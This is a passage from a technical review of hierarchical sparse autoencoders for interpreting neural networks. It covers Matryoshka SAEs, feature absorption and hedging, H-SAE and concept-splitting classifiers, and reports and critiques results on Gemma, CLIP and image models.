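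- Targeted probe perturbation starts with a separate classifier for each of several classes. The experimenters zero the latents for one class and compare the drop in that classifier's accuracy with the drop in the others.

Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably higher than all six flat designs on both. These scores come from separate classifiers, so they don't measure whether the language model's own output would change in only one respect.

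Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether Matryoshka SAEs have fewer latents for combinations such as "red triangle". They found that decoder directions in Matryoshka SAEs were much less similar to their nearest neighbours than those in flat SAEs. They then trained a second, smaller SAE on each SAE's decoder directions. If many directions are combinations of a few building blocks, the second SAE should reconstruct them well. For their largest dictionaries, it explained 55% of the variance in the flat SAE's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's.

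However, neither measure distinguishes overlap from nesting. An absorbing latent such as (p + c)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent p, so less absorption would lower both measures even if the dictionary had just as many "red triangle" latents as before.

The nested losses seem to be responsible for the improvement. With three groups instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. Giving the small prefixes less weight in the loss had a similar effect. With ten groups, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the predictions were much worse and the latents harder to interpret. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most scores for Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady, while those for flat SAEs often declined. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises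 SAEBench's results in much the same way, but adds that Matryoshka training doesn't fully resolve the problems of SAEs.

The least favourable result comes from a language model trained on chess games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, such as which piece stands on which square, and can check whether an SAE finds them. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than flat ones when L0 was 150 or less, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline at high L0 occurred because 150 active latents are a lot for a model with only 512 dimensions. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at low L0.

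### Nested sparsity levels and group penalties

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka SAE for a different design. They trained it on CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. Instead of nesting dictionaries, they nest numbers of active latents. For each input, the SAE makes one reconstruction from the single most active latent, another from the top two, another from the top four, and so on in powers of two. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

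L = Σᵢ αᵢ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

The weights αᵢ are either all equal or highest for the sparsest reconstructions. Every reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary.

This difference reverses the result in the corgi example. With the dictionary {p, c}, the best reconstruction of a corgi has an error of 1 using one latent and 0 using two. With {p, (p + c)/√2}, the combined latent reconstructs the corgi perfectly on its own, so the error is 0 at both levels. The total is 1 for the first dictionary and 0 for the second, so this loss favours absorption. The most active latent on an input is the one that reconstructs most of it, which can easily be a specific latent rather than a general one.

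The design is better suited to providing one SAE that works at many levels of sparsity. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by keeping only the k strongest activations and varying k. TopK SAEs trained with k = 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after k passed the value used in training. The nested version did slightly worse than the k = 32 SAE at the sparsest settings, but kept improving as k grew.

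After training, their SAE can drop TopK and use every positive activation. Run this way, a version with 6,144 latents and more weight on the sparse levels left 0.7% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a TopK SAE with k = 64. However, it used an average of 17% of its latents, or about 1,050, for each vector of 768 numbers. That is far more than the few dozen researchers usually aim for in language models.

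Many of its latents are still useful. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched more than 120 of them to named concepts, such as "smile". Strengthening the latents for "bearded" and "glasses" moved the output of a gender classifier built on CLIP towards "male", and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards "female".

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, change the sparsity penalty instead of the reconstruction loss. Their Exponentially-Weighted Group SAE (EWG-SAE) divides the latents into five groups and halves the penalty from one group to the next:

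λₖ = λ_base × 0.5ᵏ

Training therefore penalizes activity in the first group 16 times as heavily as activity in the last. Li and Ren report less absorption without a loss in reconstruction quality.

The corgi example suggests when this could work. If the dog latent has penalty weight λ₁ and the corgi latent has λ₂, the total penalty for a corgi is λ₁ + λ₂ with separate latents for p and c, and 1.41λ₂ with absorption. Absorption therefore loses its advantage only if λ₁ is below 0.41λ₂. The dog latent would have to sit at least two groups further along, where the weight is a quarter as high. Training favors this placement to some extent, because a low weight reduces the total penalty most when the latent is often active. But if the corgi latent also fits in that group, absorption again gives the lower penalty. The nested reconstruction loss has a similar weakness when parent and child share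 a group.

### Feature hedging

The argument for Matryoshka SAEs assumes that a small dictionary represents general concepts correctly. *Feature Hedging* disputes this. When an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts in its data, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing parts of several related concepts into one latent.

Suppose that half of the inputs are p (ordinary dogs) and half are p + c (corgis), and that the SAE has only one latent and no constant vector b. If the latent's direction is p, the SAE reconstructs ordinary dogs exactly but misses c on every corgi, so the average squared error is 0.5. The best direction is about 0.85p + 0.53c, which reduces the average squared error to 0.19. (This direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), whose entries are the average products of the inputs' coordinates.) The SAE then reconstructs an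 ordinary dog as 0.72p + 0.45c, which wrongly includes some of the corgi direction c.

Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the sparsity constraint causes absorption. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, while absorption gets worse as it grows. Hedging also adds the child feature to both the encoder weights and the decoder direction of the parent latent; absorption changes only the parent's encoder weights.

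*Feature Hedging* demonstrates the effect with a one-latent SAE and two features, a parent and a child, at right angles in 50 dimensions. The parent was present in a quarter of the inputs, and the child occurred in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The eigenvector calculation gives nearly the same ratio, 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the child to the parent's latent doesn't make the latent active on more inputs.

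Hedging doesn't require nested features, so it can also affect overlapping attributes. When the two features were independent, the single latent matched feature 1. When feature 2 was more common alongside feature 1 but could also occur alone, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty and separated them under a strong one. When feature 2 was less common alongside feature 1, the latent contained a negative component of feature 2, whatever the penalty. In both correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features. With nested features, a second latent would lead to absorption instead.

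The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. For each old latent, they computed the difference between its direction and the same latent's direction in a copy of the SAE that had trained for equally long without new latents. They measured how much of this difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. The hedging degree is the average over all old latents, and a value above zero indicates hedging.

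On Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 came to respond to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to such files.

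The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE have to work as small SAEs, so they should be especially prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes the method as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. Bussmann and colleagues' absorption score of 0.05 is consistent with this, because a dog latent that includes part of the corgi feature is still active on every dog. Their erasure tests are better evidence about hedging, since zeroing a mixed latent would damage several concepts at once. Matryoshka SAEs did better than flat SAEs on those tests, so for the concepts tested, the reduction in absorption seems to outweigh the extra hedging.

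### Balancing the two errors

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder weights and hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* proposes a balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each prefix its own weight βₘ:

L = Σₘ βₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

This is the usual Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the loss of a flat SAE when only the full dictionary has a weight above zero.

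The researchers tested this on a parent feature with three equally common children. The inner level contained one latent, and they varied the weight of the inner loss. A weight of zero produced absorption. Training the inner latent on the inner loss alone, which is like giving that loss an infinite weight, produced hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. This was easier than learning the features from scratch, though, because the researchers initialised the SAE with the correct features and checked whether training moved it away from them.

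The balance was less exact when the children differed in frequency. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly suppressed by the rarest. One weight per level can't suit every child, so the researchers suggest learning separate weights for individual latents.

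They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight, and they trained ten SAEs for each multiple. With a multiple of about 0.75, the SAEs did better than both flat and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. But spurious correlation removal improved with higher multiples. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are both erasure tests and are supposed to measure the same thing, and the researchers couldn't explain why their results differed.

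A mild reduction in the weight on small prefixes may well help, even though Bussmann and colleagues found that a much larger reduction makes absorption worse. With a multiple of 0.75, the innermost of five levels counts about a third as much as the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues set the weights in proportion to the number of new latents at each level. With their five standard sizes, the innermost level would count only a seventeenth as much as the outermost.

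Hedging could also explain another of their results. They tried to keep the losses of larger prefixes from affecting the inner latents, so that these losses could not push the latents towards absorption. This lowered absorption at low L0, but the SAEs did worse on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. In the toy example with one parent and three children, the same change led to hedging.

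A second remedy, called snap loss, switches partway through training from the squared distance between input and reconstruction to the plain distance. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones, which encourages mixing. In the one-latent corgi example, no mixture minimises the plain distance. If corgis make up less than about 41% of the dogs, the best direction is exactly p, the direction for "dog". Otherwise it is exactly p + c, so the latent represents corgis instead of dogs in general.

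This advantage has not carried over to language models so far. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of trained SAEs on the forum LessWrong, includes versions with and without snap loss for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. It reports little practical difference between the two. On layer 12, both explained 72.6% of the variance.

### Which public dictionaries use the method?

The LessWrong release also includes SAEs for Gemma-3-1B and for every layer of Gemma-2-9B. All of these SAEs have 32,768 latents, with levels at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first two levels are much narrower than those of Bussmann and colleagues, to make the most frequent concepts easier to study. For example, one latent in the first level responds rather noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. The argument of *Feature Hedging* implies that such narrow levels should also hedge the most. In the release,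 the outer losses also train the inner latents, so that some pressure towards absorption can counteract the hedging.

The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its announcement that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), confirms only in passing that the SAEs use this training, while explaining how to build multi-layer models from prefixes of single-layer SAEs. Its training settings don't include the prefix sizes, so users can't tell from the paper where one level ends and the next begins.

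Gemma Scope 2 also penalises latents that are active very often, and an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. This may work against the purpose of Matryoshka training, because a general concept, such as a common part of speech, can be present more often than that. The latent for such a concept then has to miss some cases or share them with other latents. McDougall and colleagues list open questions that Gemma Scope 2 might help to answer, including whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting.

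## What is gained by giving each general latent its own small autoencoder?

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents ahead of specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues builds in this link by giving each general latent its own small SAE. This adds a lot of capacity for very little computation, and the researchers report better reconstruction and less absorption than in flat SAEs. It is less certain that the latents in each small SAE refine the general latent they belong to, because the evidence for this consists of examples.

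### The geometry behind the design

H-SAE copies a pattern that Park, Choe and colleagues found in the last layer of language models (*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, 2024). In that layer, the model represents the preceding text as a single vector ℓ and each token y in its vocabulary as a vector g(y). The dot product ℓ·g(y) is the token's score, and the model is more likely to produce a token next if its score is higher.

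Park and colleagues require that adding the model's vector for "animal", a, to ℓ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, including the odds between one animal and another. Adding a changes the difference between two tokens' scores by a·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). This has to be zero for "dog" and "eagle", so every animal word must have the same dot product, b, with a. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero, and they scale a so that its squared length is also b.

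The hierarchy follows from this. The vector for "mammal" has the same dot product b with a as any animal word, so subtracting a from it leaves a remainder perpendicular to a. This gives mammal = animal + (mammal given animal). The values of a category form the corners of a shape that spans only a few dimensions. Four values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form a tetrahedron, which spans three.

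Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a predecessor of Gemma-2-2B. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Before measuring any angles, they whitened the token vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out average dropped to about 0. They got similar results on Llama-3-8B.

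They also checked how adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" affects scores. It raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the scores of mammal words relative to reptile words by only 0.06 on average. The change varied across individual pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the directions are only approximately at right angles. Because a score is a dot product, this test is arithmetic on the token vectors and doesn't show what earlier layers do with such a direction.

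The right angles are harder to interpret, because almost any two random vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the same orthogonality and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Park agreed in a reply to critics on the forum that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and pointed to new ones in the second.

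One baseline pairs each child with a random parent. If two vectors of equal length are unrelated and perpendicular, the cosine between (child − parent) and parent is −0.71, so a cosine near zero does require the child to contain the parent. Random parents gave values far from zero. Another baseline shuffles the token vectors. The right angles survived shuffling because every mammal word is also on the list of animal words, and this overlap is enough to produce them. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the words used for mammal were no longer all among those used for animal. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors and moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The evidence that meaning produces the right angles rests mostly on this difference, which is real but modest.

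Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, under mild conditions, this alone makes the main axes of variation separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They found this ordering in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma-2B's token vectors. An SAE can exploit the pattern whatever its cause, but a neat family of latents might then reflect which words appear together rather than a category that the model uses in its reasoning.

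The evidence from vision models is about parents only. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a flat SAE with 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They trained the SAEs on DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image. Their images came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are WordNet entries and so have known ancestors. For each latent, they listed the classes it was active on, found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all, and computed what share of that category's classes activated the latent.

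At layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to several unrelated ones. A rare exception responded to seven kinds of bird, which is 12% of the bird classes. At layer 36, 90 latents covered a category of several classes completely, including sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. According to the discussion section, early layers align better with the hierarchy, but the results show the opposite. Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, though the measure is strict, since one stray class can widen the category from "whale" to "animal". It also makes small categories easier to cover completely, and ImageNet has only two classes of whale. Still, some general concepts get their own latents even in a flat SAE. Olson and colleagues did not test whether a specific class is the sum of its parent and a refinement.

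### From input to reconstruction

Park and colleagues noted that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird all contain the animal direction, so a flat SAE dictionary with one latent for each has to separate very similar directions. Latents for "animal", "mammal given animal" and "bird given animal" would be easier to keep apart. Muchane and colleagues later designed H-SAE to learn latents like these.

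In one of their main configurations, the top level has about 16,000 latents, each of which has 16 sublatents. An activation vector x from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and the H-SAE processes it as follows:

1. The top-level encoder computes an activation for each of the 16,000 parents, and TopK keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each active parent j, a matrix Pⱼ reduces x to four numbers. This is the down-projection into the parent's own small space.
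3. A small encoder turns these four numbers into 16 activations, one per sublatent, and keeps only the largest.
4. A small decoder turns the remaining activation back into four numbers, and a matrix Uⱼ expands them to 2,304. This is the up-projection.
5. The H-SAE adds up the contributions of all active parents and their sublatents.

As a formula, with zⱼ for the activation of parent j and dⱼ for its decoder direction:

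x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Pⱼx))

The sum runs over the 32 active parents. For a corgi, the dog latent contributes the first part and its small SAE contributes "corgi given dog". A sublatent can be active only if its parent is, so the rule that every corgi is a dog holds by construction.

This also weakens the incentive for absorption. In a flat SAE, merging "dog" and "corgi" into one latent means one fewer active latent on every corgi. In an H-SAE, sublatents don't count towards k, so a corgi already uses only one of the 32 active latents allowed, and merging doesn't reduce that number. But the incentive remains among top-level latents. If corgis are common enough to get a top-level latent, it can absorb the dog latent just as it would in any TopK SAE.

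Allowing only one active sublatent per parent assumes that the values of a category exclude each other. This is reasonable for dog breeds, but a corgi can also be a puppy. With four breeds and two ages, the small SAE would need eight sublatents for the combinations instead of six for the separate values, unless a different parent, such as one for young animals, represented the age. The design therefore handles nesting much better than overlap.

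The small spaces also have fewer dimensions than the theory suggests they need. Park and colleagues prove that the members of a natural category are represented as the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. A simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions, but the sublatents have only four, so they have to lie closer together. This does less harm when only one of them is active at a time.

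### The training objective

The loss has three parts:

L = L_recon + λ₁L_ortho + λ₂L_sparse

The reconstruction part contains the usual squared error and a second error for the top level alone:

L_recon = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖²

Muchane and colleagues set β to 0.1. The second error keeps the parents from merely turning on the right small SAE without representing anything themselves.

It also has a side effect that the researchers did not test for. Suppose again that half of all dogs are corgis (p + c) and the rest are p. If the parent has direction p, one sublatent can add c on corgis, and the H-SAE reconstructs every dog perfectly. A parent that mixes p and c also allows perfect reconstruction, because one sublatent can correct it on corgis and another on the other dogs. The two solutions therefore differ only in their top-level error, which is lower for the mixture, as in a one-latent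 SAE. This is feature hedging again, and in this example, at least, H-SAE training favors a dog latent that contains some corgi.

The orthogonality part discourages the top level from having several latents for the same thing:

L_ortho = ‖ED − diag(ED)‖ / (m² − m)

Here m is the number of parents, and E and D are the top-level encoder and decoder. The entry of ED in row i and column j is the response of latent i's encoder to latent j's decoder direction. Subtracting the diagonal leaves only the responses of latents to one another, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weight λ₁ is 0.1. Muchane and colleagues hoped this term would make latents easier to combine, but they didn't know how to measure that. They observed that it kept the share of dead latents, which are never active, well below 1%.

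The last part, L_sparse, penalizes the sum of activations at both levels, with a weight of 0.001. The researchers left out the orthogonality and sparsity parts in a smaller experiment on Gemma's token vectors. They looked at the latents for a few words and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable or hierarchical the latents were, but they report no numbers.

### Why the lower level is nearly free

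A parent's small SAE runs only if the parent is active. For one input, the configuration above needs roughly this many multiplications:

| Step | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level encoder | 16,000 × 2,304 | 36,864,000 |
| Top-level decoder | 32 × 2,304 | 73,728 |
| Down-projections | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |
| Small encoders | 32 × 16 × 4 | 2,048 |
| Small decoders | 32 × 4 | 128 |
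| Up-projections | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |

The whole lower level takes 592,000 multiplications, 1.6% of what the top level takes, and adds 256,000 sublatents to the dictionary. If all 16,000 small SAEs ran on every input, the lower level would take 500 times as many multiplications, about eight times as many as the top level. A flat SAE with the same total of 272,000 latents would need 627 million multiplications for its encoder alone, 17 times as many as the H-SAE's top-level encoder.

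However, the lower level takes about four times as much storage as the top level, because each parent's two matrices and small SAE contain 18,560 numbers, compared with 4,608 for the parent's own encoder weights and decoder direction. Together, the two levels contain about 370 million numbers, while the flat SAE with 272,000 latents would need about 1.25 billion.

In practice, the H-SAEs trained slightly faster than the flat SAEs. That was partly luck, because the flat SAEs needed an extra, memory-intensive loss to reduce dead latents, and the researchers hadn't optimised either program.

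### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Muchane and colleagues collected one billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. About half came from English Wikipedia articles and the rest from 128 other language editions. They trained flat TopK SAEs and H-SAEs with 16 or 64 sublatents per parent, making four passes through the data.

The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than flat SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. They also did better when the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma and measured its predictions. An H-SAE with 64 sublatents per parent matched a flat SAE that took four times as much computation.

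This comparison favours the H-SAE by allowing it more active latents. With k = 32, a flat SAE describes an input with 32 latents, while an H-SAE uses 32 parents and up to 32 sublatents. The extra latents could account for some of the improvement. Comparing the H-SAE with a flat SAE with k = 64 would show how much of the gain is due to the hierarchy. The gate does restrict the extra latents, since each can be active only when its parent is.

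The researchers measured absorption with SAEBench's first-letter test, checking how much of the probe direction for a letter the single best latent failed to account for. The H-SAEs scored better than the flat SAEs, and their scores worsened more slowly as the dictionary grew. Because this version of the test uses only the single best latent, its score includes ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for l and L, as well as absorption.

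Flat SAEs often have separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as a French full stop and an English one, although the model itself shares many features across languages. To test for this, Muchane and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German. They then listed the eight most active latents at the last token of each version and counted the latents that were on one list but not the other. The count ranges from 0, when the lists are the same, to 16, when they have no latents in common.

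| Languages | H-SAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| English and Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| English and German | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| French and Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| French and German | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Spanish and German | 7.5 | 9.3 |

For English and French, the two lists shared 3.8 of eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE. The improvement is modest but appears in every language pair. The lists would differ somewhat even with a perfect dictionary, since translations can end on different words.

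### Do the sublatents refine their parents?

None of these measurements tests how a parent relates to its own sublatents. Better reconstruction only requires the sublatents to be useful when the parent is active. Muchane and colleagues rely on examples to support their claim that H-SAE learns a semantic hierarchy, with a few in the paper and hundreds more in an online notebook.

Some of the examples are convincing. A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". Others fit less well. A latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement, marriage and divorce, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. "Stanford" sits under "Bay Area" because it is located there, and a latent for airports has one sublatent for airports in the US and another for the size of an airport. These are related topics as much as they are general and specific concepts, as one might expect if the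 geometry comes from words that occur together.

The paper also chose examples in which the sublatent was strongly active, which is often not the case. In the experiment on Gemma's token vectors, the word "Chicago" activated a latent for big cities at 0.41, but that latent's best sublatent, which responds most to "Madrid" and "Barcelona", reached only 0.001. The latent for US states worked better, with a clearly active sublatent for the Midwest. A random control would help, such as asking people to tell a parent's own sublatents from another parent's. Grandien and colleagues later proposed a score that measures whether children are more specific than their parents. After testing current SAE designs on image data, they concluded that good hierarchies are still hard to obtain.

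The way the H-SAE measures distance may be one reason for weak hierarchies. When Muchane and colleagues trained on Gemma's token vectors without whitening them first, the latents had no coherent meaning. Whitening is also part of Park and colleagues' theory, but it relies on the token vectors, so it applies only to the last layer. Nobody knows the right equivalent for layer 20, and the main experiments used ordinary distance. Muchane and colleagues suggest that a better measure could greatly improve interpretability.

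### Splitting the concepts of an image classifier

The same idea has a more practical use in interpretable classifiers. A concept embedding model first predicts labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and then classifies the image using only its representations of these concepts. A person can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one, and the model then updates its answer. Researchers call this correction an intervention. But someone has to label every concept in the training data.

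*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses SAEs to find finer concepts without more labels. Its method, Concept Splitting, starts with a trained concept embedding model. For the concept "contains vegetables", it collects the model's vectors for that concept from all images predicted to contain vegetables, and trains an SAE on them. Each latent is a candidate sub-concept, perhaps "contains onions", and the images that activate it become its positive examples. A separate SAE does the same for the remaining images.

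The researchers then train a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) on the original labels and the new ones. In an H-SAE, the parent decides whether its children can be active. A HiCEM works in the other direction and computes the parent from its children. If p⁺ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies vegetables, and p⁻ is that of the likeliest sub-concept that rules them out, the probability of vegetables is

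p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

With 0.9 for onions and 0.2 for the likeliest sub-concept on the other side, for example, p is 0.85.

Hill and colleagues evaluated the sub-concepts by holding back the labels of some finer concepts and matching each concept to the discovered sub-concept that fitted it best. They scored the matches by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The control is a HiCEM with the same structure but no labels for the sub-concepts.

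| Dataset | Sub-concept score, control | Sub-concept score, Concept Splitting | Task accuracy, original model | Task accuracy, HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 92% | 92% |
| Drawn shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% |
| Bird species | 0.81 | 0.85 | 76% | 74% |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98% | 98% |
| Rendered kitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 66% | 65% |

The discovered labels clearly help, and they lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. But the scores cover only sub-concepts that matched a held-back concept with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, so they don't measure how many of the SAE's latents are meaningful.

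A user study with 20 participants partly addresses this. On ImageNet, which has no finer labels, Hill and colleagues had an image-and-text model name some of the discovered sub-concepts. Participants accepted the name as an example of the parent concept, or as the same concept, in 68% of cases, compared with 4% for random words. When shown an image that supposedly contained the sub-concept, they agreed that it did in 55% of cases and disagreed in 39%. The sub-concepts are far better than chance, but many of their labels are wrong.

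The hierarchy itself contributes less than the labels do. When the researchers gave the discovered sub-concepts to an ordinary concept embedding model, which treats them as a flat list, it predicted them as accurately as the HiCEM did. On the bird dataset, its task accuracy was higher than the HiCEM's (79% against 74%). When a person corrected sub-concepts, the HiCEM's accuracy usually improved, and for birds and kitchens it improved more than the flat model's. A few corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

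The rule for corrections has the same limitation as H-SAE's single sublatent. When a person confirms that an image contains onions, the HiCEM sets every other vegetable to zero, even if the image also contains carrots.

### Deeper levels

A single SAE finds only one level below the labelled concept. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) therefore replaces it with HiSAE, a hierarchical SAE modelled on H-SAE. Each top-level latent again has its own sub-dictionary, which is used only when that latent is active, so "apple" can lead to "red apple". Unlike H-SAE, HiSAE has no down-projection and lets 16 sublatents per parent be active instead of one. HiSAE could in principle have further levels, added in the same way, but the paper stops at two.

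They also adapted the classifier. Their Deep-HiCEM joins the vectors of all sub-concepts and compresses them into one, whereas the older model took a weighted sum. To test the deepest level, they made a new set of 12,000 kitchen images with five kinds of apple, five kinds of potato and three kinds of pepper. Using only broad labels such as "contains fruit", the method found matches for most of these varieties in every run. The average score was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. Task accuracy was 58%, about the same as for a HiCEM with one level of sub-concepts (57%) and a plain concept embedding model (59%).

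The size of the HiSAE makes these matches less impressive than they seem. It has 4,096 top-level latents with 512 sublatents each, about two million in total, and it analyses vectors of only 16 numbers. Up to 32 top-level latents and 512 sublatents can be active on one vector. With so many candidates, some are likely to fit any given variety of apple, and the researchers need the held-back labels to find them. In a real application, a person would have to pick out the useful sub-concepts by looking at example images.

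Corrections to discovered concepts were also less reliable than in the shallower model. They often helped but sometimes made the classifier less accurate, particularly on the new kitchen images. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased, in which case a person's correct answer could mislead a classifier that had learned a slightly different concept. Correcting the original, labelled concepts worked as well as before.

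## Can a sparse autoencoder learn its own tree of concepts?

In the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues, every general latent has the same number of sublatents, and a sublatent cannot move to another parent. Two designs from 2026 relax these constraints. HSAE links similar latents and revises the links during training, while Tree SAE moves unused children to parents that could benefit from more. Both produce more consistent parent-child pairs than the SAEs they were compared with. But the Tree SAE paper also shows that two latents can almost always be active together and still have unrelated meanings.

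### HSAE: several dictionaries and the links between them

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds on feature splitting. When a larger SAE splits a latent, the resulting latents are its natural children. Researchers can look for these parent-child links after training the smaller and larger SAEs separately, but HSAE (a different design from H-SAE) learns the links while training SAEs of several sizes together.

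The main version has four levels, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and about 50 latents are active at each level. Every level is a complete SAE that reconstructs the input independently. In an HSAE, the dog latent may be at a different level from the corgi latent, so the corgi latent has to represent the dog part too, whereas in an H-SAE it only has to add "corgi given dog" to the dog latent's contribution. In the notation of the earlier examples, the direction of the HSAE's corgi latent should be close to p + c.

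The training loss has this general form:

L = Σₗ (‖x − x̂ₗ‖² + λₗSₗ) + ρC

x̂ₗ is the reconstruction at level l, and Sₗ is that level's sparsity penalty. The training program keeps adjusting λₗ to hold L0 near its target. C is the structural loss, which penalises parents and children that don't fit together, and ρ sets its weight. Increasing ρ makes the hierarchy more consistent but eventually makes reconstruction worse.

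HSAE also swaps parents and children at random during training. If the corgi latent sometimes has to stand in for the dog latent, the two need to carry similar information. The swap rate r is 5%. (Read literally, the printed formula keeps the parent only 5% of the time, but Luo and colleagues also write that r = 0 and ρ = 0 together would leave a set of independent SAEs, so r must be the rate of swaps.)

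To choose a parent for latent c, HSAE compares its encoder weights e_c with those of every latent one level up:

parent(c) = argmaxₚ cos(eₚ, e_c)

It repeats this every 5,000 training steps because the latents keep changing. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, so the latents form a forest of separate trees. Each level has twice as many latents as the one above it, so parents have an average of 1.6 children each.

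### Do HSAE's parents and children fit together?

The root latent of one tree responds to references to time in general. Its children are a latent for daily timescales and another for longer periods. The daily latent divides into latents for words such as "today", the word "day" itself, and parts of the day such as "morning" or "pm". Another tree starts from finance and ends in latents that separate taxes and fees from commercial payments. Luo and colleagues warn that these labels oversimplify what the latents respond to, and that a child can be active without its parent.

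They measure how often that happens with activation coverage, the share of a child latent's activations on which the parent is also active:

coverage(p, c) = P(p active | c active)

A second measure treats the children as a summary of the parent. It predicts that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counts the parents for which the prediction is wrong (the Hamming distance). The baseline is a set of SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately and linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. All the SAEs in this table have an L0 of about 50:

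| Activations | Coverage, HSAE | Coverage, separate SAEs | Wrong predictions, HSAE | Wrong predictions, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% | 23.2 | 34.6 |
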